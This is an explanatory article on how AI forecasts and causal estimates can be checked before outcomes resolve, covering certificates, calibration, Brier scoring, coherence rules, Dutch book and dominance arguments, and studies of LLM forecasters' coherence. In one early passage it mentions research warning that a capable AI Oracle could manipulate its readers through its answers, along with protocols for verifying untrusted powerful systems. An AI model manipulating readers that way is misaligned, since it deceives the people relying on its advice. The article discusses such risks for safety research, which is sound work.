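# Checking AI forecasts and causal claims before the outcome is known

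## What can and cannot be checked when a forecast is given

A forecast is a claim about something nobody has observed yet, often given as a probability. A causal estimate is a claim about how much one thing affects another, such as by how many days a drug shortens an illness. Governments, hospitals and investors act on such claims well before anyone can know whether they are right, and AI systems now supply some of them. How much a recipient can check when a claim arrives depends a great deal on the question.

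Sometimes the recipient can check an answer completely. If a program gives 89 and 97 as factors of 8,633, anyone can multiply them to confirm the answer, whether the program was well written or lucky. But if a program gives a 30% chance of a US recession by the end of 2028, the recipient can read the reasoning and look up the figures behind it, but no calculation available today can confirm the 30%.

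Computer scientists use the word "certificate" for something supplied with an answer that lets a checker confirm the answer without trusting its source. The factors have a certificate, but the 30% lacks one. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) argues that programs for complex tasks should always supply one. Its first example is a program that decides whether the dots in a network can be coloured red and green so that every line joins a red dot to a green one. A bare "yes" or "no" is of little use to a user who suspects a bug. If the answer is yes, a certifying program also returns the colouring. If the answer is no, it returns a closed loop with an odd number of lines, around which two colours cannot alternate. The user can check the loop without knowing how the program found it.

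A partial check can expose some wrong answers but, unlike a certificate, cannot establish that an answer is right. McConnell and colleagues trace the idea back to al-Khwarizmi, whose book on algebra described a partial check for multiplication. Casting out nines, the version that schools used to teach, replaces each number with its remainder after division by nine. For 37 × 43 the remainders are 1 and 7, so the product must leave a remainder of 7, as the correct answer, 1,591, does. An answer of 1,691 leaves 8, so it is certainly wrong. But 1,519, which has two digits swapped, also leaves 7, so the check misses the error. Every check on the truth of an uncertain forecast before its outcome is known is also partial.

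### Why AI designers cannot insist on certificates

Whether an answer can be checked matters to people who design AI systems that only answer questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls such a system an Oracle and warns that a sufficiently capable one could manipulate its readers through the content of its answers. One strict remedy would be to release only answers that a simple program can verify, such as proofs of theorems that the designers chose in advance. This would probably be quite safe, but it would exclude most of what people would want from a very capable adviser, such as which treatment to try, how a policy would turn out, or how likely a war is.

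Cryptographers have been widening the range of answers that can come with a proof. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives protocols in which a weak verifier confirms a long computation by a powerful and untrusted system, even when the computation consults an outside source such as human judgment or the web. In one version, the verifier spot-checks a few of the source's answers. This version requires the computation to be robust, meaning that its output would stay the same if a small fraction of the source's answers were wrong. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) removes that requirement by having the source sign its answers, which lets users and auditors check the resulting certificate.

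Neither result shows whether a forecast is true. For the recession question, a proof of this kind could show that a particular model, given particular data, really does output 30%, which would be useful because it rules out tampering. But confirming the 30% itself would require data on the economy over the next two years, which no verifier has yet. Similarly, a signature shows where an answer came from, but not whether it was correct.

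*AI and World Models* (2026) identifies the same gap in proofs that a system is safe. Software can reliably verify a symbolic proof, but any proof about safety in the world depends on a model of the world. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes an AI that answers with probabilities and has no stake in the outcome. The paper counts a system as honest if it approximates the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from a starting set of assumptions and a fixed body of data. It acknowledges, as a limit on its guarantees, that these probabilities can be mistaken when the data are thin or the assumptions poor, so a system could meet this standard of honesty perfectly and still give a bad forecast.

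### Three kinds of claim

A forecast of "a recession by the end of 2028" can eventually be scored, because someone will settle whether it happened, though the wait may be long. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is a survey built around questions of this kind. Each has a resolution rule and a date, and the forecaster answers using only information available beforehand. The rule needs some care, for example in specifying who decides that a recession has begun.

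A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if some condition holds, so it can be checked against an outcome only if the condition is met. For example, if Congress does not pass a carbon tax in 2027, no outcome can be compared with a forecast of how likely a recession is by the end of 2028 if it does. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) allows such questions to resolve as "None", as well as yes or no. No future event can settle a counterfactual forecast, such as whether unemployment would have stayed below 8% if the US government had rescued Lehman Brothers in 2008, because its condition has already failed.

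People react to forecasts, so a forecast that resolves can still be partly counterfactual. Armstrong and O'Rourke simulated this with 26 fictional companies whose profits responded to published predictions. A company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction, so a company headed for a profit of 6, with a published forecast of 6, ended up with 7.8. They trained a small neural network only on the rounds in which nobody saw its prediction. Its error fell to zero in those rounds but not in the published ones, because it had learned to predict what profits would be if its forecast were not published. A warning about an epidemic presumably has a similar effect when it keeps people at home, and a bad score for that warning would be hard to interpret.

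Causal estimates have a deeper problem because they depend on an outcome that did not happen. Suppose a patient takes a drug and recovers in five days. The drug's effect on her recovery time is Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the five days she took to recover with the drug and Y(0) is the time she would have needed without it. Waiting longer or keeping better records cannot reveal Y(0), because she took the drug.

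Researchers can estimate the drug's average effect over many patients by comparing those who took it with those who did not. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have had similar outcomes. If doctors mostly gave the drug to the sickest patients, severity affects both treatment and recovery, and the drug will look worse than it is. Statisticians call this confounding. Armstrong and O'Rourke also need a comparison when they try to reward an Oracle for good advice. If a funder asks which research project is most likely to succeed and then funds only that one, there is nothing to compare its success with. They suggest also funding a second project, picked at random from the same list, to provide the comparison.

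### What one outcome settles

Forecasts that resolve are the easiest of these claims to check, but a single outcome can refute one only if it gave a probability of 0% or 100%. If a forecast gives a 30% chance of a recession beginning in 2027, a recession that year would not show that the forecast was wrong, since events with a 30% chance happen three times in ten, and the absence of one would not show that it was right.

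Many outcomes together can show whether a forecaster is calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) reports an early test using 85 forecasts of rain. It rained only about half the time when the stated probability was 80% or more, and 7% of the time when it was below 20%. The forecasts were therefore informative, but the forecaster needed to rescale them.

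Testing calibration requires many forecasts. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 events a 30% chance, 30 should happen, give or take about 5, so a count of 40 would be reason for suspicion. With only ten such forecasts, four events instead of three would mean almost nothing.

A forecaster can also be calibrated while knowing very little. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is calibrated but gives no information about which days will be wet. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who can randomise their forecasts can guarantee long-run calibration for any sequence of events, even with no knowledge of the weather.

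A score that also rewards telling wet days from dry ones is therefore more useful. The standard one is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. Brier worked through ten rain forecasts, three of which preceded rain. They score about 0.095 on this scale, against 0.21 for saying 30% every time. (His original formula counts the errors on "rain" and "no rain" separately, which doubles every figure.) In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), the best of three AI forecasters scored 0.134 on 1,499 questions. Its higher score does not mean it is worse than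 the rain forecaster, because the two answered different questions and some questions are harder than others.

Brier's aim was a score that forecasters could not improve by "hedging", which here means stating something other than what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and reports p. The expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

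The Brier score is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster that believes an event has a 30% chance expects a score of 0.21 if it reports 30% and 0.30 if it reports 0%. If the score were the absolute difference instead, the expected scores would be 0.42 and 0.30, and the forecaster would do better by exaggerating. A scoring rule is called proper if a forecaster expects its best score when it reports what it believes. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule strictly proper if no other report has an equally good expected score, and the Brier score meets this condition.

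A proper scoring rule gives forecasters an incentive to report their beliefs faithfully, even when those beliefs are foolish. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, point out that q is sometimes misleadingly called the true probability, when it is only one forecaster's belief and another forecaster may hold a different one. Luck also still affects the score on a single question. If 30% is the best estimate of the chance of a recession, a forecaster who says 80% will still score better than one who says 30% three times in ten.

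### What a check is worth

A forecast can't be scored before the outcome is known, and a single score afterward is weak evidence about the forecaster. A partial check can still provide evidence that a forecaster is reliable, meaning that its forecasts, once resolved, beat a stated standard, such as the Brier score from always giving the base rate (the overall frequency of the event). The strength of this evidence is the check's likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which reliable forecasters pass the check divided by the rate at which unreliable ones do. After a forecaster passes, the odds that it is reliable equal the prior odds multiplied by this ratio.

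If 100 reliable and 100 unreliable forecasters take a check that 90% of the reliable ones and 60% of the unreliable ones pass, 90 of the 150 that pass are reliable. A pass therefore raises the probability that a forecaster is reliable from 50% to 60%. Only 10 of the 50 that fail are reliable, so a failure lowers the probability from 50% to 20%. A pass multiplies the odds of reliability by 1.5 and a failure divides them by 4, so a failure is considerably stronger evidence than a pass. The result also depends on the starting probability. Someone who gave the forecaster a 10% chance of being reliable should raise it only to about 14% after a pass.

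The same ratio applies to the arithmetic examples. No wrong answer passes a certificate check, so the ratio for a pass is infinite. Every correct product passes casting out nines, and so does about one wrong product in nine if the errors are random, which gives a pass a ratio of about 9. If the errors are mostly swapped digits, nearly all the wrong products pass too, so the ratio falls to about 1 and a pass is almost no evidence that the product is correct. The value of the same check therefore depends on what kinds of mistakes the wrong answers contain.

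This difficulty is worse with forecasters, because usually nobody knows the pass rates of reliable and unreliable ones. Estimating those rates requires forecasters whose reliability is already known from resolved questions, and no claims about 2050 have been resolved. Analysts have to use rates from shorter-term questions and hope that they carry over. Multiplying the ratios of several checks also requires assuming that the checks do not all catch the same faults. The rates also change once passing becomes a goal. If developers train unreliable forecasters until 85% of them pass instead of 60%, a pass raises a 50% probability that a forecaster is reliable only to 51%. Selection can also make a pass less informative, even without training. A company that builds twenty forecasters and shows its customers one that passed will nearly always have one to show.

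Four checks can be made before the outcome is known. A coherence check tests whether a forecaster's answers to related questions obey the laws of probability. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a forecaster would fail this check by giving both main US parties a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election. A backtest runs the method on past questions to find what *Hindcast* (2026) describes as the probability a model would have assigned before anyone knew the outcome. In an audit, outsiders rerun the code on the data and examine whether the assumptions behind the answer are defensible. An agreement check tests whether other forecasters, working independently, arrive at similar numbers.

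## Coherence: what contradictory probabilities prove

A set of probabilities is coherent if a single assignment of probabilities to complete scenarios could produce all of them. Suppose a forecaster gives one probability that a US recession will begin by the end of 2028 and another that unemployment will pass 6% by then. There are four possible scenarios: both events happen, only the recession does, only the high unemployment does, or neither does. The forecaster's answers are coherent if the four scenarios can be given non-negative probabilities that sum to 1 and match each answer when added over the scenarios where that event happens. If the forecaster gave 30% for a recession, for instance, the probabilities of the two scenarios with a recession must sum to 0.3.

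The table below lists the main rules that follow from this definition. They are among the ten that Paleka and colleagues use to check AI forecasters.

| Rule | Condition | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 60% for a recession, 60% for no recession |
| Implication (if A happens, so must B) | P(A) ≤ P(B) | 30% for a recession by the end of 2027, 25% for one by the end of 2028 |
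| Conjunction | max(P(A) + P(B) − 1, 0) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)) | 70% for A, 60% for B, 20% for both (the minimum is 30%) |
| Conditional probability | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 50% for A, 40% for B given A, 30% for both (it should be 20%) |
| Total probability | P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) + P(B given not A) × (1 − P(A)) | 50% for A, 40% for B given A, 10% for B given not A, 30% for B (it should be 25%) |

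Checking a few answers at a time can miss incoherence in the full set. If exactly one of three candidates will win and a forecaster gives them 50%, 40% and 30%, any two of those numbers could be right together, but the three add up to 120%. A full check looks for a single set of scenario probabilities that fits all the answers. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, points out that linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can do this, and that a forecaster who passes cannot fail any further coherence test on the same answers. However, each new question can double the number of scenarios, so 30 questions can produce more than a billion.

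### The Dutch book argument

The classic argument for coherence is about betting. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to a recession and 60% to no recession, and will buy or sell a ticket on either outcome for 60 cents. Each ticket pays $1 if its outcome happens. A bookmaker sells the forecaster one of each for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the forecaster loses 20 cents either way. If the forecaster had given 40% to each, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets for 80 cents and collected $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss to one side is called a Dutch book. The philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned the danger in passing in 1926, and the statistician Bruno de Finetti built a theory of probability on it in the 1930s.

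The argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* begins with the premise that someone who believes an event to degree q should find it acceptable to buy or sell, for q dollars, a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. A theorem shows that if these prices break the laws of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. The argument concludes that degrees of belief ought to obey those laws. It also needs the converse theorem, because coherence might otherwise offer no protection against such a loss. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved in 1955 that if the prices obey the laws, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

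The link between belief and betting is the easiest part to attack. People can hold a belief and refuse to bet on it. They may also accept either of two bets but not both, like someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus and is offered two $2 bets. Defenders can replace dollars with utility (how much the person values each result), but then they have to assume that the utility of two bets together is the sum of their separate utilities.

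Another objection is that the same theorem seems to make incoherence an advantage, since an incoherent forecaster is guaranteed a profit if the bookmaker reverses every bet. The philosopher Alan Hájek replies that a sensible bettor accepts favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. A coherent bettor who gives 50% to each side would therefore buy both tickets at 45 cents each, which also guarantees a profit. Incoherence isn't needed for a sure gain, but it is what exposes a bettor to a sure loss.

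Incoherent probabilities can also come from logical ignorance. Someone who has not heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved might give it a probability of 90%. This is strictly incoherent, because the theorem is a necessary truth, but it may be a reasonable response to the person's evidence.

Many philosophers now read the argument as being about inconsistency, which the lost money illustrates. Christensen's *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996) argues that incoherent beliefs justify treating every bet in a set as fair when the bets cannot all be fair, and that this is a defect even if nobody ever bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that beliefs justify bets only in combination with preferences, so the defect may not lie in the beliefs themselves. It concludes that the argument does show a defect in how someone evaluates options, given idealised assumptions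 about how beliefs relate to those evaluations.

Someone checking a forecast can ignore most of this dispute, because they only need to know whether the numbers can all be right. The true chances of a recession and of no recession sum to 100%. If a forecaster's two answers sum to 120%, its errors on the two questions total at least 20 percentage points, whatever the true chance is and whether or not the forecaster would bet on its answers.

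### Dominance: a guaranteed better score

De Finetti also gave an argument that uses the Brier score, where lower is better, instead of bets. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to a recession and 60% to no recession. Exactly one of the two will happen, so its total score over the two questions will be 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 either way. Giving 50% to each would have scored 0.50.

We can see why by plotting the two probabilities as a point in a square. The possible outcomes are the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts lie on the line between them. The total Brier score is the squared distance from the forecast to the corner for the outcome that occurs. Moving from (0.6, 0.6) to the nearest point on the line, (0.5, 0.5), brings the forecast closer to both corners. By Pythagoras's theorem, this lowers the score by the squared length of the move, which is 0.02, whichever outcome occurs.

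In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007), Predd, Osherson and colleagues proved that, under any continuous, strictly proper scoring rule, every incoherent set of forecasts has a coherent alternative with a lower (better) total score in every possible outcome. No coherent set has such an alternative. In their example, a forecaster gives 95% to an event and 55% to a broader event that includes it. The coherent pair 60% and 90% scores better in all three possible outcomes: 0.17 against 0.205 if both events happen, 0.37 against 1.105 if only the broader one does, and 1.17 against 1.205 if neither does. Their proof assumes that the total is the sum of a separate score for each question. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) obtains similar results under much weaker conditions.

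The guarantee covers the total score over the related questions, but a user of the forecast may care about only one of them. If a recession does begin, the original 60% scores 0.16 on the recession question, and the corrected 50% scores a worse 0.25. The score on the opposite question improves by more, from 0.36 to 0.25, but someone who had planned only around the recession forecast would have been better off with the original 60%.

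The theorem still allows an incoherent forecast to be better than a coherent one. Suppose the true chance of a recession is 10%. A forecaster who gives 99% to a recession and 1% to no recession is coherent and has an expected total score of 1.76. One who gives 20% and 90% is incoherent but has a better expected total of 0.19. The theorem applies to the incoherent pair, since 15% and 85% would beat it in either outcome, but the improvement is just 0.005. The coherent forecaster is wrong by 89 percentage points on both questions, so passing the check puts no limit on the errors, although failing it proves that they have at least a certain size.

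A forecaster can also pass these checks without knowing anything about the events. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything satisfies the rules for negation and total probability. Those answers also satisfy the rules for implication and conjunction. Of the five rules in the table, they break only the one for conditional probability, since 50% of 50% is 25%, and that rule is a weak test when the condition is improbable. A forecaster who treats every scenario as equally likely would pass all five. We therefore need data to find out whether more coherent AI forecasters also tend to be more accurate, because the theorems don't establish this.

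### Measuring incoherence in noisy forecasters

Under a strict test, a set of probabilities is either coherent or not. Almost all AI forecasters would fail this test because they often give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice. Paleka and colleagues give the example of an election model that puts a candidate at 48% with one random seed and 50% with another, a difference too small to justify rejecting the model. A useful measure of incoherence should be close to zero for small discrepancies like this and grow with larger ones.

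One measure of incoherence is the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster, if its probabilities were prices offered by an automated market maker. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to r receives log r − log p if the event happens and log(1 − r) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't, with natural logarithms and payoffs in dollars.

Say the forecaster gives p to an event and q to its negation. The trader does best by moving the two prices to r and 1 − r, because the logarithm is concave and any pair that did not sum to 1 would earn less in both outcomes. Adding up the payoffs on the two questions, the trader earns

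2 log r − log[p(1 − q)] if the event happens, and

2 log(1 − r) − log[(1 − p)q] if it doesn't.

Raising r increases the first amount and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is largest where they are equal. This happens when r/(1 − r) = √(p(1 − q)) / √((1 − p)q), and substituting that value of r gives a profit of

−2 log[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)].

If q = 1 − p, the pair is coherent, the bracket equals 1 and the profit is zero. For probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the bracket is √0.20 + √0.30 ≈ 0.995, so the profit is about 0.01, or one cent. The trader makes this profit by moving the prices to roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.51 give a profit of only about 0.0001, and 0.48 and 0.50 give about 0.0004.

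This profit is the guaranteed improvement from the dominance theorem, with a logarithmic score in place of the Brier score. The choice of score matters near 0 and 1. The pairs (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01) both miss a total of 1 by 0.1, and correcting either would improve the total Brier score by 0.005. With the logarithmic score, the improvement is about 0.057 for the second pair, more than five times as much as for the first. This seems right, because the two answers in the second pair imply an 11% and a 1% chance that the event will not happen, which would be a very large disagreement for an insurer.

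### Coherence over time

A forecaster can also be incoherent in how it revises its answer to a single question. Its probability today should equal the average of the probabilities it might give tomorrow, weighted by how likely it is to give each one. A forecaster that expects to raise its estimate tomorrow should therefore raise it now.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn this requirement into a test. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in the forecast, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a forecaster who updates correctly, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The proof needs only a little algebra. If a forecast goes from p to p′, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

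(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

When the first forecast is made, p is known and the expected value of p′ is p, so the expected value of the right-hand side is zero. The same is true of every later step, and therefore of the whole path.

Suppose a forecast starts at 0.5 and goes to 0.8, 0.4 and then 0.7. Its movement is 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.34, but its uncertainty falls by only 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.21.

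A single path like this is weak evidence of incorrect updating, because movement equals the fall in uncertainty only on average. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of someone forecasting whether two fair coins will both land heads. If the first lands heads and the second tails, the correct forecasts are 25%, 50% and 0%, with movement of 0.31 and a fall in uncertainty of 0.19. Paths on which the first coin lands tails have movement of only 0.06, which brings the average back to 0.19. For a question that starts at 50%, they prove with a fairly simple bound that correct updating has at most a 5% chance of producing movement above 2.69, and their simulations suggest that the real cutoff is about 1.31. A movement of 0.34 is far below both.

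Many paths together can be strong evidence because good and bad luck should cancel out. Over 200 independent questions that all start at 50% and run until they resolve, total movement should average 50, and Augenblick and Rabin show that it has at least a 95% chance of being between 14.6 and 85.4. If all 200 followed the path above, the total would be at least 86, even with the smallest possible final jumps, which occur if every event happens. Augenblick and Rabin's main test compares average movement with the average fall in uncertainty and is much more sensitive than this check on the total.

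They applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found about 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty could account for. Forecasters produce this pattern when they overreact to news or give too little weight to what they already knew. Random noise in the reported numbers also adds movement, which matters for AI forecasters whose answers vary from run to run. In one of their simulations, noise raised measured movement by about 8% when 95% of reports for beliefs near 50% fell within a band 20 percentage points wide. For noise alone to explain the excess in the human forecasts, that band would have to be nearly 50 points wide.

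A forecaster can pass this test with bad forecasts. One who never revises passes because their forecasts show no movement and no fall in uncertainty. One who updates correctly within a mistaken model of how elections or epidemics work also passes. The test also can't detect a bad revision from exactly 50%, because 2p − 1 is then zero. Adding the final outcome to the end of each path exposes many of these forecasters, but only once the questions have resolved.

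## Does coherence predict accuracy in AI forecasters?

Paleka and colleagues ran the first systematic test of whether more coherent AI forecasters are also more accurate. They used questions that had resolved after every tested model's training cutoff (the stated end date of its training data), so they could compare each model's incoherence with its Brier score.

One set of 242 questions came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and resolved between May and August 2024. A language model wrote another 1,000 from news articles, and an AI search tool supplied their outcomes. The authors' checks found that the tool's error rate was below 5%. For each of ten rules, GPT-4o then built groups of linked questions, such as a question and its negation. Eight language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta made the forecasts, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. They answered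 every question separately, so they could not adjust one answer to fit another.

The table gives the correlation, across forecasters, between incoherence and the Brier score. A correlation near 1 means the more incoherent forecasters were also less accurate, and one near 0 means incoherence had little relationship to accuracy. "Profit" is the guaranteed trading profit described in the previous section. "Sampling" measures how many standard deviations the answers lie from those of a coherent forecaster that estimates each probability from a random sample of scenarios.

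| Rule | Forecasting sites, profit | Forecasting sites, sampling | News, profit | News, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Implication | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Negation | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| Total probability | 0.20 | 0.77 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

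The conditional rule predicted accuracy best. Its top correlation, 0.92, is the highest of 40 (ten rules, two measures and two question sets), so luck probably contributed to it, but the rule's other three correlations are at least 0.69. The negation rule did much worse. On the news questions, forecasters that broke it more often tended to have slightly better Brier scores.

One possible reason is that answering 50% to everything passes the negation rule but not the conditional one. But this can't be the whole explanation, because that strategy also passes the conjunction rule, which predicted accuracy fairly well on both sets.

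Paleka and colleagues tested only a small number of forecasters, and some were the same model with a different prompt, so they were not independent. Even with ten independent forecasters, an observed correlation of 0.6 means the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.9. To be cautious, they left out forecasters with Brier scores worse than 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, because including them would have made the correlation look stronger.

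A more serious problem is that better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate, so the correlation could exist even if coherence were only a sign of general capability. For comparison, Paleka and colleagues correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, and found correlations of 0.55 on the questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 on the news questions. The combined coherence measures correlated somewhat more strongly with the Brier scores on both sets, but with so few models the difference could be noise. A cleaner test would compare equally capable models that differ in coherence. Differences in training cutoffs also complicate the comparison, because more recent data gives a model an advantage in accuracy without necessarily affecting its coherence.

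None of these models was close to coherent. o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of late 2024, failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from forecasting sites and 52% on news questions. A failure meant being at least as incoherent as giving an event a 50% chance and its negation a 60% chance. On the same two sets of questions, respectively, o1-mini failed the conditional rule 41% and 66% of the time, and even the simple implication rule 27% and 18% of the time.

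### Making forecasters coherent

If incoherence caused a large part of a forecaster's errors, removing it should improve accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini. Their program took a question, generated a related one such as its negation, and asked the model for both probabilities. It then treated the probabilities as market prices and returned the price the original question would have after a trader exploited the incoherence between them. They also applied the procedure to its own output, up to four times.

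The new answers can still be incoherent, because each one depends on a different related question. Suppose the model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it, and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The procedure returns about 55% for the first question and 65% for the second, so the two answers still differ.

Patching the model's inconsistencies made it more coherent on the targeted rules, most of all on negation, but did not reliably improve its coherence on other rules or its Brier score. The experiment suggests that fixing a particular inconsistency is not enough to make a model more accurate, even though coherence and accuracy are linked across models.

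Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. They started with a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the web for articles published before each question's release. Another model wrote the negation of every question, along with a chain of broader or narrower events for most questions and a full set of alternative outcomes for some. The forecaster answered each of these separately and gave its reasoning. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then read all the questions, answers and reasoning in the group and revised the probability for each question. Yuan and colleagues had trained this model on earlier questions, with roughly equal weight on the Brier score, on coherence, and on staying close to the original forecasts.

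The test used 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, which regularly publishes questions drawn from prediction markets and public datasets. ForecastBench released these questions between May and July 2026, after both models came out. The revised forecasts had a Brier score of 0.138, compared with 0.152 for the originals, an improvement of 9.3%, and the three measures of incoherence fell by 82% to 90%.

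Yuan and colleagues also tried simpler methods and versions of their own method with parts removed. The table gives the change from the original forecasts, so a negative number is an improvement. A "sum error" means that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes covering every possibility do not add up to 100%. An "order error" means that an event gets a higher probability than a broader event that includes it.

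| Method | Brier score | Sum errors | Order errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| No training for coherence | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Ten runs of the same question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| GPT-5.1 revising with the reasoning | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |
| Nearest coherent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
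| Full method without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make its answers coherent, without the reasoning | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

In this table, accuracy and coherence did not improve together. When Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the reasoning behind the original forecasts, it improved the Brier score by 5.8% but hardly reduced the order errors. When they gave it only the questions, the probabilities and the rules, its forecasts became perfectly coherent but their Brier score got 4% worse.

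The Brier scores in the top three rows are too close to distinguish statistically. Training for coherence made no measurable difference to accuracy, and neither did showing the model related questions instead of repeated runs of the same one. Removing the reasoning eliminated most of the gain. Yuan and colleagues have shown that a forecaster can become more coherent and more accurate at the same time, but most of the extra accuracy seems to have come from learning to weigh the evidence in the reasoning, and coherence by itself contributed less than 3%.

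Yuan and colleagues warn that replacing incoherent forecasts with the nearest coherent ones can make an accurate forecast worse. In their example, a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These can't both be right, because any win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. The nearest coherent answer is 45% for both. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, the 40% forecast was exactly right and the correction made it less accurate.

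This is consistent with the dominance theorem, which guarantees only a better total score. The squared distance from the true chance rises from 0 to 0.0025 on the first question and falls from 0.04 to 0.0225 on the second, so the total falls from 0.04 to 0.025.

Yuan and colleagues computed the Brier score only on the original question in each group, so the theorem did not guarantee any improvement, and the 2.8% was an empirical finding. The theorem did not guarantee an improvement for Paleka and colleagues' program either, because it corrected several answers and kept only one. GPT-5.1 could reach perfect coherence and lose accuracy because not every coherent set of answers is an improvement.

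### How coherent current models are

Researchers disagree about whether incoherence is still a problem. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, describe the logical consistency of most models as "largely mature". They calculated two coherence scores for 21 models on their benchmark, Prophet Arena, which takes questions from the US prediction market Kalshi. The first is the share of events for which the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes sum to about 1, and every model scored between 0.993 and 0.996. The second measures how often a model puts nested outcomes in the right order, for example by giving Bitcoin at least as high a chance of ending 2026 above $200,000 as above $220,000. These scores ranged from 0.901 for Grok-3-Mini to 0.999 for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort.

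Prophet Arena is an easy test of coherence. A model receives all the outcomes of an event in one prompt and gives all its probabilities in one reply, so it can check whether they add up. The prompt also includes the latest market price of each outcome, and a model that stays close to those prices will inherit much of their coherence.

The GPT-5.1 forecaster that Yuan and colleagues started with is newer than any of those 21 models, but its forecasts were far less coherent when it answered related questions separately. The mean squared error for an event and its negation was 0.047, equivalent to the two probabilities adding up to about 22 percentage points more or less than 100%. For sets of three or more exclusive outcomes, the equivalent miss was about 47 points. Squaring gives large misses extra weight, so the typical miss was probably smaller. The forecaster's Brier score was 0.152 on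 the original questions and 0.176 on their negations, although a coherent forecaster must get the same score on both.

Some of this incoherence is random variation between runs. Averaging ten runs of each question cut the squared error for negations by 76%, so most of that error was noise. But averaging cut the error for the larger sets by only 21%, so asking again would not fix most of it. The forecaster did a new web search for each question, so it may often have used different evidence.

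Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested a harder rule on seven models, including several of the latest ones. The predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose would sometimes compute a probability by averaging over possible explanations, which only makes sense if its answers obey the law of total probability. Potash's questions test whether current models' answers obey it. In one of them, three newspapers with different track records report on whether a textile plant will close. The model gives the probability that the plant will close, the probability that one of the papers is careful, and the probability of closure if that paper is careful and if it is careless. Each answer comes from a separate call. The correct answers are 30.7%, 25.8%, 11.4% and 37.4%, and they fit together:

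0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

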